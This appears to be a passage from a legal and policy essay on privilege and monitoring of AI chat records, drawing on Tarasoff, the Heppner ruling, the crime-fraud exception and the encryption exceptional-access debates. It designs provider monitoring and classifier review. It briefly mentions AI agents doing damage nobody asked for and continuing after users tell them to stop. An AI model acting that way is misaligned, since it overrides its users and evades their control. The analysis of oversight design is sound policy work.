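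Therapists may have a duty to act when a patient is dangerous. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts the case that established it. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her, and he then killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose such a duty, 17 permit therapists to disclose the danger, and four do neither.

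Lior favours a limited duty of this kind for AI companies. She argues that it would be easier to justify than a therapist's, because users of a general-purpose chatbot are owed less confidentiality. In a related argument, some plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases allege that OpenAI knowingly let ChatGPT provide "pseudo-psychological treatment" and so owed a duty to report, according to their complaint as quoted in Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT*.

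Courts will have many chances to decide the question. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) cites NPR's count of more than 30 earlier suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms to or by chatbot users. Lior reports that in one against Google, a father alleges that the company's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it, and that his son then killed himself.

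Tarasoff's case was simpler than most of these, because Poddar had named his victim to trained clinicians who knew him. Lior concedes that even clinicians predict violence badly and that AI companies would raise many false alarms. She also worries that a broad duty would encourage companies not to look, since a company that never learns of a danger might escape blame for ignoring it. That would give providers a bad reason to offer unmonitored access. She expects courts to reject deliberate blindness as an excuse. If she is right, a provider that sold unmonitored access could still face a claim that it should have known of the danger.

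### Heppner and the rulings that differ

The leading American ruling on AI and privilege concerns Bradley Heppner, a Texas finance executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home in November 2025. His lawyers claimed privilege on the grounds that Heppner had given Claude information he had learned from them, had meant to use the results to get their advice, and had then shared the results with them. But they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

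Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled against Heppner on February 10, 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, starts from the usual definition, under which privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to decide the matter. He also found that the chats were not confidential. He thought it a closer question whether Heppner had sought legal advice. Because no lawyer had sent Heppner to Claude, Rakoff asked whether he wanted advice from Claude itself, which tells users that it cannot give legal advice. Sharing the documents with his lawyers later did not make them privileged.

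Rakoff relied largely on Anthropic's privacy policy for his finding on confidentiality. Under the version he cited, Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, trained on them, and could disclose personal data to regulators and in connection with litigation, even without a subpoena. He added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by doing so.

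Better terms would not have made Heppner's chats privileged, because Claude would still not have been a lawyer, but they could matter a great deal to a law firm. Rakoff wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have worked like a lawyer's agent, and privilege can cover a client's conversations with such an agent. A judge would then have to decide whether the chats were confidential. Del Pizzo and Singh (2026), in *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research*, suggest that a court might also decide differently about a tool whose provider does not train on its users' content. The law firm HSF Kramer is more cautious, because many enterprise contracts still let the provider disclose content in response to legal requests. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) extends Rakoff's reasoning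 to some enterprise services that non-lawyers use to ask legal questions.

The terms that counted against Heppner concerned collection, training and disclosure. Rakoff did not hold that a text stops being confidential when software scans it. Zero data retention would not have helped Heppner either, because the FBI took the documents from his home, not from Anthropic.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff rejected this because the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own. Several judges in civil cases have disagreed:

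| Case (2026) | Who had used the AI | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Warner v. Gilbarco, federal court in Michigan, February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Opponents could not have her AI materials |
| Morgan v. V2X, federal court in Colorado, March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product protected, but he had to name the AI tool |
| Tate v. Legacy, Texas Business Court, June | A company with lawyers | ChatGPT conversations protected, apart from pages that were not real work product |
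| Assini v. Hayward, New York state court, June | A defendant without a lawyer | Opponents could not get his ChatGPT account from OpenAI |

The difference comes mainly from how people lose each kind of protection. A client usually gives up attorney-client privilege by sharing the protected information with any outsider, but gives up work-product protection only by sharing it with an opponent or making it much likelier that an opponent will find out. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that the judge in Warner described AI programs as "tools, not persons". On that view, sharing information with an AI program is not sharing it with an opponent. The federal civil rule and its Texas counterpart also protect what a party prepares, with or without a lawyer.

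*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls Heppner the "lone outlier", but attributes the difference mostly to the cases' circumstances rather than a real conflict between them. This explanation is convincing for cases where the AI user had no lawyer. It is less convincing for Tate, where the company had lawyers, as Heppner did, and the judge still protected a non-lawyer's AI chats.

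None of these civil rulings gives a talk with an AI the same privilege as a talk with a lawyer. The judge in Warner did not consider attorney-client privilege, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026). Twigger, who hosts a podcast on electronic evidence, reports that another judge thinks Heppner and Warner are both correct under current law, but that the law of privilege needs rethinking.

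### Proposals for an AI privilege

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed going much further. He raised the idea of AI-client privilege in an interview with *The Atlantic*, according to Altchek's *Sam Altman says society may decide we need AI-client privilege*. He later argued that talking to an "AI doctor or AI lawyer" should get as much protection as talking to a human one. OpenAI's dispute with the *Times* gave the company a motive to argue for this, as Barczentewicz observes in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*. But Altman did not ask for an end to monitoring. In his 2025 essay on teenagers and privacy, he wrote that automated systems would still look for serious misuse and that people might review the gravest cases, such as threats to life or a massive cyberattack.

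Robbins opposes any privilege for conversations with an AI. He argues that every recognized privilege protects a trusting human relationship in which the listener has an enforceable duty to keep the secret. An AI system has no licence to lose, as a lawyer does, and its provider can change its terms. Robbins adds that people would shield evidence from disclosure by passing it through a chatbot, and that the secrecy would mainly protect AI companies from scrutiny.

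The laundering objection seems the easiest to answer. Attorney-client privilege covers conversations but not the facts or existing documents discussed in them, so the manager cannot hide an invoice by emailing it to her lawyer. An AI privilege could have the same limit. Legislators could also bind providers' staff to secrecy and punish breaches. It would be harder to supply a professional who knows the client and can tell an angry remark from a plan.

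The Tumbler Ridge order partly supports Robbins's point about scrutiny. CP24 reports that OpenAI and Altman fought to keep the killer's logs sealed, while the provincial government opposed sealing and no individual in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but the logs were also evidence against it. An AI privilege would therefore have to belong to the user, or to the user's estate after death, and the provider should not be able to invoke it for its own benefit.

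The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* raises the further problem of what the provider may do with the chats. Hiding them from a court is hard to justify while the company that holds them studies them for advertising or training. The think tank suggests that a credible privilege might require providers to be legally forbidden or technically unable to read protected chats. Only the technical version conflicts with Altman's exception for serious misuse, because a statute could forbid every use of a protected chat except a search for a short list of grave harms.

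Robbins prefers narrower laws that limit how long providers keep sensitive chats and what they do with them, with a judge supervising access where lives are at stake. These laws would probably do more for most people than a privilege would. A privilege helps only in a lawsuit or an investigation, while deleting chats sooner also protects against thieves and curious employees.

### The crime-fraud exception, step by step

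Even lawyer-client privilege does not protect a client who uses a lawyer to commit a crime or fraud. An opponent who invokes this crime-fraud exception has to establish several things in sequence.

The exception applies only if the client was committing or planning a crime or fraud at the time of the conversation. It depends on the client's intent, so it can apply even if the lawyer is innocent. Advice about past wrongdoing stays privileged, as does advice that talks the client out of a crime or fraud. If the manager asks whether a break-in would be illegal, is told that it would, and drops the idea, she keeps her privilege.

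The conversation must also have furthered the crime. Having a lawyer draft the false contract that gets her man into the building meets this requirement, but telling her divorce lawyer about the break-in over lunch does not.

Often nobody can tell whether a conversation furthered a crime without reading it, and reading it destroys the secrecy that the client may be entitled to. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in United States v. Zolin (1989). The Internal Revenue Service was investigating the taxes of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, and wanted tapes of meetings between church officials and their lawyers. The Court held that a judge may examine such material in private if the government first presents facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the examination may reveal evidence that the exception applies. To show this, the government can use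 any relevant evidence that it obtained lawfully and that no court has found privileged. The judge may still decline, for example because there is too much material or it is unlikely to matter.

Disclosure to the other side requires further proof. In Zolin, the Supreme Court did not decide how strong that proof must be, and the lower courts differ. Many require probable cause to believe that the client was committing or planning a crime and that the conversation furthered it. In civil cases, the federal appeals court for the western states requires proof that this is more likely than not. Only the conversations that furthered the crime lose their protection.

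Investigators who seize a lawyer's files or a suspect's computer face the same problem on a larger scale. Prosecutors often use a filter team, a group of agents and lawyers with no other part in the case, to sort the material and pass on only what is not privileged. Judges have sometimes distrusted these teams because their members work for the same government as the prosecutors. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped a filter team from going through the files of a Baltimore law firm. Agents had taken about 52,000 of a lawyer's emails, and only about 0.2 percent involved the client under investigation. A judge can appoint an independent lawyer to do the sorting instead. In Heppner's case the government agreed to set the documents aside unread until Rakoff had ruled.

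### A rule for opening confidential AI records

Each of these steps has a rough equivalent for a provider whose customers have been promised confidentiality:

| What happens in the law | What could happen with an AI record |
|---|---|
| The lawyer hears everything | A classifier checks everything, and no person reads it |
| The lawyer refuses to help | Software blocks the answer or pauses the account |
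| A judge looks in private after a first showing | An independent reviewer reads the flagged passages after a flag for a listed grave harm and some supporting fact |
| The other side sees the evidence after a further showing | Investigators, victims or the police see the relevant passages if serious harm is more likely than not |
| A filter team removes privileged material | Reviewers remove unrelated material and take no part in the investigation |

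The person who decides whether to open a record should have no stake in the decision. That excludes the provider's sales staff, who want to keep the customer, and its investigators, who want to confirm their suspicions. For a small group of customers with special confidentiality, a retired judge or outside lawyer on call could decide, perhaps under a contract that neither the provider nor the customer could end alone.

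Disclosing a secret to more people should require stronger evidence. In the earlier illustration, only about 8 percent of flags were right. The Zolin test is whether a look *may* reveal something, and one chance in twelve could be enough if the suspected crime would kill thousands, though not for a small fraud. After careful review, about 62 percent of the remaining accounts were malicious. That passes a more-likely-than-not test on average, but if the provider reported all of those accounts to the police, more than a third of the customers reported would be innocent. A provider might reasonably warn a potential victim at that level of confidence but require stronger evidence before naming the customer.

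The rule should also cover dangers for which the customer is not to blame. The crime-fraud exception requires a guilty client, but a thief may be using the customer's key, or an AI agent may be doing damage that nobody asked for. Rule 1.6(b) is a better model because its exception for death and bodily harm applies no matter who causes the danger.

Customers should normally hear about a request before anyone reads their content, so that they can explain an innocent project or point out that the material is privileged. If the warning would let the harm go ahead, they should hear afterwards. Early notice clearly helps when a customer's key has been stolen, because the customer can cancel it, but when the customer is the suspect, it can tip them off. There is a precedent for delayed notice in American wiretap law, which lets a judge authorize secret interception but normally requires that the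 people named in the order be notified within 90 days of its end.

An appeal is most useful before disclosure, because nobody can unread a document. But since a 2009 Supreme Court decision, a party who loses an argument about privilege in an American court usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal, although a person whose papers are held by someone else can sometimes appeal at once. A provider could do better by keeping the passages sealed for a few days while an outside panel hears the customer's objection. After an emergency disclosure, the panel could order the provider to restore the account, delete its copies and ask the recipients to delete theirs.

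Anything reviewers find about other subjects should stay sealed. A flag for malware, for example, should not expose the same user's questions about a divorce. Heppner's 31 documents became available as a set, but a chat log may cover years of a person's life. Anthropic's published retention rules would need to define flagged content more narrowly to meet this standard.

### Where the translation fails

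Courts work too slowly to hear arguments about an agent's logs while its attack is still under way. The Supreme Court ruled on the Scientology tapes more than four years after the tax authority issued its summons for them. GPT-6.2 Astra captured AISI's hardest simulated network in about five hours.

Lawyers deal with urgency by refusing to go on, which they can do without asking a judge or revealing a secret. A provider can likewise pause an agent within seconds and leave the decision about opening its record to a slower process. It can do so on weak evidence, because a short, mistaken pause does less harm than reading a client's files. But even a short pause may be harmful if, for example, a hospital is using the agent to arrange patient transfers. A provider could reduce the danger by blocking only the suspicious connections, or by giving customers like this a person they can reach at any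 hour.

The requirement of outside evidence is a more serious difficulty. The tax authority already had reasons to suspect Hubbard before it asked for the tapes. With an AI system, the first sign of trouble may be the conversation itself. Someone designing a pathogen at home has no victims yet and may have bought nothing unusual. If a classifier's flag can start the process, the provider is using the secret content to justify looking at it, which Zolin's first showing was meant to prevent. If a flag isn't enough, some of the most dangerous users will go undetected.

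Of the 1,090 accounts flagged earlier, 90 are malicious. Suppose that half of the malicious accounts and 5 percent of the innocent ones also show some suspicious fact from outside the conversation, such as a complaint from a victim. If reviewers need such a fact before they can read an account's content, they read 95 accounts instead of 1,090, of which 45 are malicious and 50 are innocent. The other 45 malicious accounts escape review. That seems acceptable when the crime is ordinary fraud. For weapons that could kill thousands, a strong flag alone should probably be enough for one independent person to read the account's content.

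Scale is another obstacle, because nobody could give every flagged consumer a hearing before something like a judge. Rakoff's opinion mentions an AI platform with more than 800 million weekly users. If its classifier flagged one account in a thousand and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, the reviews alone would take about 133,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 67 people. At the same rate, a special tier of 5,000 business accounts would produce about five flags, so careful hearings are practical for the customers who already get the best terms. Consumers would need a simpler process, such as automatic notice and a panel that checks a random sample of the reviewers' decisions.

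The crime-fraud exception also works only if evidence survives. A lawyer remembers what his client said, and a court can make him testify once privilege no longer applies. A provider with strict zero data retention has no record for a court to open. Heppner kept copies at home, but a careful criminal would not. Confidentiality modeled on legal privilege therefore requires a sealed record to be kept for at least a short time, even if nobody ever reads most of it.

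Such a record causes problems for people with a legal duty to delete information. In a Kansas trademark case, a court order allowed a party to submit the other side's confidential files to an AI tool only after certifying, among other things, that he could delete them from it. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the defendant, Alan Tillman, left Airbnb's files on his own drive, gave OpenAI's coding agent access to the folder, and argued that he had uploaded nothing. On December 2, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files and barred Tillman from using AI on them. Tillman had admitted that he could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked.

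A lawyer under a similar order could have the same trouble with any compulsory 30-day record that the provider holds. If the record were in the law firm's own storage, the firm could at least see it and confirm its deletion after 30 days. But a firm that could delete it sooner could also destroy evidence of its own crime. To prevent that, someone else must control deletion until then, and the independent reviewer needs a key that works without the firm's consent. A thief or a government could then try to get that key.

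## What the encryption debates teach about built-in access

Governments have wanted a built-in way to read encrypted communications, usually called exceptional access, since the early 1990s, when encryption strong enough to defeat a wiretap became cheap. Some of the inventors of modern encryption have argued against it for almost thirty years, and their reasons are relevant to any plan to keep confidential AI records that an outsider can open.

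End-to-end encryption lets only the devices at the two ends of a conversation read it. Each phone makes a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Each phone then combines its own private key with the other phone's public key to compute the same secret. Someone who sees only the public keys can't compute it. The phones use the secret to make a new key for each message, then delete that key. This provides forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals a phone's current keys can't unlock messages recorded last month. The company in the middle carries only scrambled text, so it can't give a court readable messages, though it may know who wrote to whom and when.

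### From the Clipper chip to a silent listener

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and still let the government listen. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains the principle, known as key escrow. At the start of each call, the chip sent a copy of that call's key, locked with a second key that the government knew. The government planned to split each chip's second key between two agencies, so that neither could listen alone.

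The chip also had to stop people from leaving out the copy of the key. A receiving chip therefore refused to decrypt a call unless the block of data containing the copy passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, noticed that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random block would pass one time in 65,536. A user could have a computer try random blocks until one passed, and send that. The encryption would still work, but police would find a meaningless number where the key should have been. Blaze estimated that the search would take about 42 minutes on average with the hardware he tested.

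NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the chip met its basic design objective and that nobody had to use it. The flaw did not help eavesdroppers, but it let people use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access. Anyone with something to hide could also buy a different product. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

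The 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI was about a locked phone rather than messages in transit. Two attackers had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI wanted to open an iPhone that one of them had used for work. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit so the FBI could keep guessing. Apple refused, arguing that the same software could open other phones and that other governments would ask for it. The Justice Department dropped the case that March after an outside company found a way in, and no higher court ruled on the order. The department's inspector general later found that the FBI unit responsible had not asked all its outside suppliers for help until shortly before the government went to court.

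In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, suggested another method, in which a messaging company would quietly add the police to a suspect's chat as an extra member. An app already encrypts a group message for everyone in the group, so nobody would have to weaken the encryption, but the company would have to hide the new member from the others. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among those that signed an open letter against the idea in 2019. The signatories objected that users would no longer know whom they were talking to, and that a feature for hiding a police officer could also hide somebody else. No large messaging service has announced that it adopted the method.

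*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) says that GCHQ officials also argued in their 2018 essay that criminals would not simply change services once they knew about the access. Anthropic's cases give this some support, since attackers kept returning to Claude even though the company publishes reports about catching them.

### Scanning before encryption

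In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to scan photos uploaded to its iCloud storage service for child sexual abuse images. The iPhone would compute a short fingerprint of each photo and compare it with fingerprints of images already identified by child-protection groups. The phone would attach the encrypted result to the photo, and Apple could open an account's results only after it reached about 30 matches. Employees would then check the pictures before making a report.

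Within two weeks, outside researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from existing iPhones and produced unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022. It later said that scanning for one kind of content could lead to searches for others.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a broader measure, a law against child sexual abuse that would have let authorities order services to search messages, including encrypted ones. In practice this meant scanning them on the user's device. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation. The version the states approved in November 2025 drops the obligation to scan. One critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025)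 argues that it still rewards or penalizes services according to whether they scan "voluntarily".

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo already scan unencrypted messages voluntarily under a temporary EU rule. EU governments adopted the rule in July 2026, and it exempts apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

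Negotiators are now arguing about a permanent law. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the choice as either letting services scan all users or requiring them to scan suspects. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a German diplomatic cable from November, according to which at least nine governments want to allow searches for known images, new images and grooming, meaning adults' attempts to win children's trust to abuse them. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, only of particular users, and only with prior approval, which Rudl describes as a judge's permission.

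In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law, but that agreement now looks less secure. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports on a paper leaked on December 1, in which the Irish presidency of the Council proposes removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on users' devices. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed a letter opposing them. The negotiators hope to finish on December 8. If they fail, the temporary rule continues until April 2028.

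### The British order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection puts the keys to a user's iCloud files on the user's devices, so Apple cannot open the files even under a court order. The British government gave Apple a secret "technical capability notice" requiring it to keep the ability to open them. Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing the feature from British users.

Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reports that Britain limited its demand to UK users after a broader one failed in 2025, and that Apple is challenging the new version too. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national-security cases, confirmed that the notice exists. It has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and Martin reports that a hearing will follow in the first half of 2027. The notice's text is still secret. Two days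 after the ruling, users outside the UK could still turn the feature on, according to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

Officials presumably wanted access to a few suspects' files. The most visible result so far is that users across Britain have lost a security feature, while a careful criminal can still encrypt files before uploading them.

### The security argument

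Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists wrote the standard technical critique of key escrow in 1997. When Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) reissued it as *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption*, they reported that nobody had answered their technical concerns. They trace most of the danger to three things that governments wanted and ordinary businesses did not: access without the user's knowledge, access in every product, and access within a very short time at any hour. In their view, the hard part is keeping a very large system from also releasing data to the wrong people, not building a small one that lets a company recover its own files.

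Most of the same people returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann and colleagues, 2015), when American and British leaders renewed their demands. They argue that access for the authorities would force engineers to give up forward secrecy, because someone would have to keep keys that phones now delete. Such access would also add complexity. Each new feature can interact with others in unexpected ways, and a feature meant for secret use is harder to test than one everybody can see.

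They also worry that if one set of keys opens everything, whoever steals those keys can open everything too. Engineers normally protect such keys by storing them offline or dividing them among several people, but both precautions are impractical when police want data quickly. Neumann and colleagues point out that Chinese agents had already hacked Google's database of surveillance targets, probably to learn which of their own people the Americans were watching.

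Nobody has found a way to build access that works only for good governments. Apple made this argument in 2016. If a British company builds access into an app that has users in China, the Chinese police could demand it too. The company could refuse, but it could no longer say that access was technically impossible.

The pressure to widen the purpose matters most for scanning. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that scanning on a device can fail, that criminals can evade it, and that governments can abuse it. A phone that compares photos with a list of fingerprints will search for whatever is on the list, and the phone's owner can't tell whether a fingerprint belongs to an abuse image or a political cartoon. The EU talks show this pressure in practice. Detecting grooming requires software that interprets what people write to each other, which is a far more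 general tool than the list needed to detect known images.

But the EU's history also shows that purposes don't always widen and that opposition can narrow a proposal. Between 2022 and June 2026, negotiators dropped compulsory scanning of everyone and provisionally excluded encrypted messages.

Proponents of the security argument acknowledge that it has a limit. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 1998 that they were explaining the costs of key recovery, and that weighing the benefits was up to policymakers and the market. Someone could accept everything they say about the risks and still think access was worth having.

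### The case for access

Police can get a judge's permission to search a suspect's house, open her post or put a microphone in her car. Martin quotes a British government spokesperson who argues that the online world is no different, and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should decide such questions. The argument is serious because a rule that puts some evidence beyond the reach of any warrant protects a kidnapper as much as a journalist, and no parliament voted for it. Child-protection groups add that some of the tools already work. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, calls the matching of known images effective and privacy-preserving.

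Police have sometimes overstated how much evidence they are losing. Neumann and colleagues recall that an FBI unit warned in 1992 that wiretaps could become useless within three years, with at most 40 percent of them intelligible. That did not happen. The FBI later told Congress that it had been unable to open almost 7,800 phones in the 2017 fiscal year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. *The Washington Post* put the real number at perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. That is still a lot of phones, and some must have belonged to murderers and their victims. The error weakens the claim that police are losing their ability to investigate, but detectives still have phones they can't open.

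A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Princeton University made the most useful attempt at a compromise. Its members included a former general counsel of the FBI and Susan Landau, who also helped write the 2015 and 2021 critiques. The group's paper, *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), rejected both the view that nobody should look for ways to give police access and the view that police cannot protect the public without access to everything. The group found no promising approach for messages in transit. It thought phones that police had already seized were a better place to start, because an officer would have to hold each phone to search it, which rules out mass searches.

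The group also proposed tests for any design. The means of opening one phone should not help anyone open another. It should be available only through a proper legal process, with an audit trail. Ordinary users should not become noticeably less secure. The group did not endorse a design that passed these tests, but the tests suit a sealed AI record fairly well because it is also stored data that someone might open one customer at a time.

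### Salt Typhoon as a test

In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese state-backed hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, were inside the networks of large US telephone companies. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine hacked companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A 1994 law requires phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the hackers may have had access to these wiretap systems for months.

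This supports the claim that systems built for police attract spies, and that large companies can fail to protect those systems. Someone who knows which phone numbers the FBI is tapping can warn the people using them or feed those people lies to repeat on the phone.

The hack is weaker evidence that the 1994 law caused the damage. The hackers seem to have got in mostly through stolen passwords and old flaws in network equipment, and a phone company can listen to unencrypted calls whether or not it has special equipment for the police. Without the law, the hackers would have found fewer records of police surveillance, but perhaps just as many call records.

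An older case in Greece shows more directly that intruders can exploit built-in wiretap access. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's, by secretly switching on wiretap functions that the manufacturer had built into the network's software.

After Salt Typhoon, CISA advised officials and other likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. The US government thus concluded that, for these people, the danger from spies outweighed the inconvenience to the police.

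### Why a model provider is not a telephone company

The part of the security argument about breaking a private channel doesn't apply to ordinary AI services. A telephone company carries a conversation between two other people, but a model provider runs the machine at one end of the conversation, and that machine has to read the request to answer it. Running a classifier on the same machine therefore doesn't require anyone to weaken encryption or keep a key that would otherwise be deleted.

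The provider is a party to the conversation, so checking a request as it passes creates much less new danger than opening an encrypted message would. But being a party doesn't entitle the provider to do what it likes with the text. A doctor is also a party to a conversation with a patient, and still has to keep it secret.

AI models also give people abilities they didn't have before. Two burglars can plan a break-in over Signal, but they could also have planned it in a park, and Signal doesn't help them pick the lock. GPT-6.2 Astra can find a way into a hardened company network that neither burglar could have found. Encrypted messaging deprives the authorities of evidence about a crime that people could already commit, whereas an AI provider may be supplying part of the means, so it has a stronger reason to monitor how the model is used.

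A further difference favours monitoring. Conspirators can use a private code that only they understand, but a model has to be able to interpret a request to answer it, even when an attacker has disguised it.

The old argument still applies to stored logs. Neumann and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their analysis covered access to readable data as well as encrypted data, and gave social networks as an example. A 30-day record of what banks, law firms and laboratories ask a frontier model would be much more valuable to a spy than most people's messages, because users explain their problems to a model in detail and attach the documents.

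Spreading the records among customers helps somewhat. Suppose 1,000 customers keep their own logs, each with a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year. On average, thieves get ten customers' records a year, and they almost never get all of them. A central store with the same 1 percent chance also exposes an average of ten customers a year, but it does so by exposing all 1,000 about once a century. It also justifies a far more expensive attack. But the provider probably has better security than most of its customers, and if its scanning software can read all 1,000 logs, a thief who tampers with that software may be able to read them all too.

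An exempt tier could avoid much of what made key recovery dangerous. The system would cover a few thousand customers instead of every product in the world, and those customers would know about it from their contracts. Since the provider can pause an account first and open its records later, there is also time to use keys that several people hold.

A common way to protect a key is to divide it among three people so that any two can use it. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance of compromising each holder in a year, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single holder. If each person is unreachable 10 percent of the time, at least two are available about 97 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single holder. The arrangement is therefore safer and more reliable, as long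 as the failures are independent. Three people who use the same flawed software or answer to the same government offer much less protection. The two agencies that were to hold the Clipper keys both belonged to the executive branch. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1998 that splitting keys would not by itself remove the difficulties of a large, fast and secret system.

The risk that monitoring will expand beyond its original purpose may be greater with AI than with messages. Apple would have needed a new set of fingerprints to search for something else. A provider whose classifier is a language model can redirect it by changing a few sentences of instructions. Anthropic loosened its published wording on human review in about a month, apparently without a government request. Customers would more easily notice an important change if their contract listed the permitted subjects of monitoring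 and an outside auditor checked the instructions.

Europe's choice between scanning everyone and searching suspects is harder to apply to AI. Parliament's approach, which requires a named user and a judge, would protect honest AI users very well, but it has the same problem as Zolin's demand for outside evidence, because a provider often has no suspect until software has checked the requests. Parliament's conditions fit better later, when a person wants to read what the software has flagged.

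### When the provider cannot see inside

Confidential computing removes the main difference between a telephone company and a model provider. If the model runs inside hardware that the provider can't look into, the provider passes along encrypted text that it can't read, just as Signal does, even though it still owns the machine running the model. Anyone who wants investigators to have access then has to build it in, and the choices are much the same as in the encryption debates.

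| Proposal for messages or files | Equivalent for a sealed AI service | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Key escrow, as in the Clipper chip | The hardware saves each chat under a reviewer's key | Whoever steals the key can read every saved chat |
| A silent listener, as GCHQ officials proposed | The provider installs software that also sends chats to the police, and hides the change | Users can no longer trust the proof of which software is running |
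| Scanning on the device, as Apple planned | A classifier inside the hardware sends out a flag | Someone adds new subjects, or the classifier flags innocent people |
| An order to keep access, as Britain gave Apple | A government requires the provider to offer only a service it can read | Every user in that country loses the sealed service |

The objections raised in 1997, 2015 and 2021 all apply to these designs. Each design makes the sealed hardware more complicated. A reviewer's key is a concentrated target for attackers, a government that learns of the key can demand to use it, and a list of forbidden subjects can grow. The British case suggests that a provider under pressure might stop offering sealed AI in one country rather than build a secret way in.

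One Clipper problem would be easier to solve in a sealed AI service. A Clipper caller could forge the copy of the key because both ends of the call belonged to users. In the AI service, the hardware at one end has the readable text and can make the copy itself, so the user can't substitute a random number.

The case for built-in access is also stronger than it was for messages, because an AI model still gives people new abilities when nobody can see the conversation. But unlike a messaging company, an AI service can refuse a recognizably dangerous request without anyone outside learning of it, as in Meta's Incognito Chat. Such refusals do much less against an attacker who divides the work into innocent-looking pieces or keeps opening new accounts.

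The hardware would have to release some information to catch such an attacker. Even if that were only a flag without content, like Tinfoil's, a thief who stole the flags would learn whom the provider suspected. Salt Typhoon copied that kind of information from the phone companies. An attacker who could check whether his own account was flagged would know when to switch to a new one.

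## Automated monitoring that the provider's staff cannot read

An ordinary log lets a provider compare a customer's requests, but the provider's staff can also read it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system meant to preserve this comparison, in which software reads the stored text but nobody at the AI company does. The two systems differ mainly in who hears about a problem, and therefore in who can stop it.

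### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already ran a classifier on each request from its zero-retention customers. Private Safety Processing adds a check that looks at several requests together:

1. The system saves encrypted copies of some interactions, normally in storage that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's software opens related interactions and compares them. It looks for repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, accounts that work together, threats disguised as routine research, and agents that keep going after their user has told them to stop.
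3. If it finds such a pattern, it sends the customer a full alert and sends OpenAI only the category and severity.
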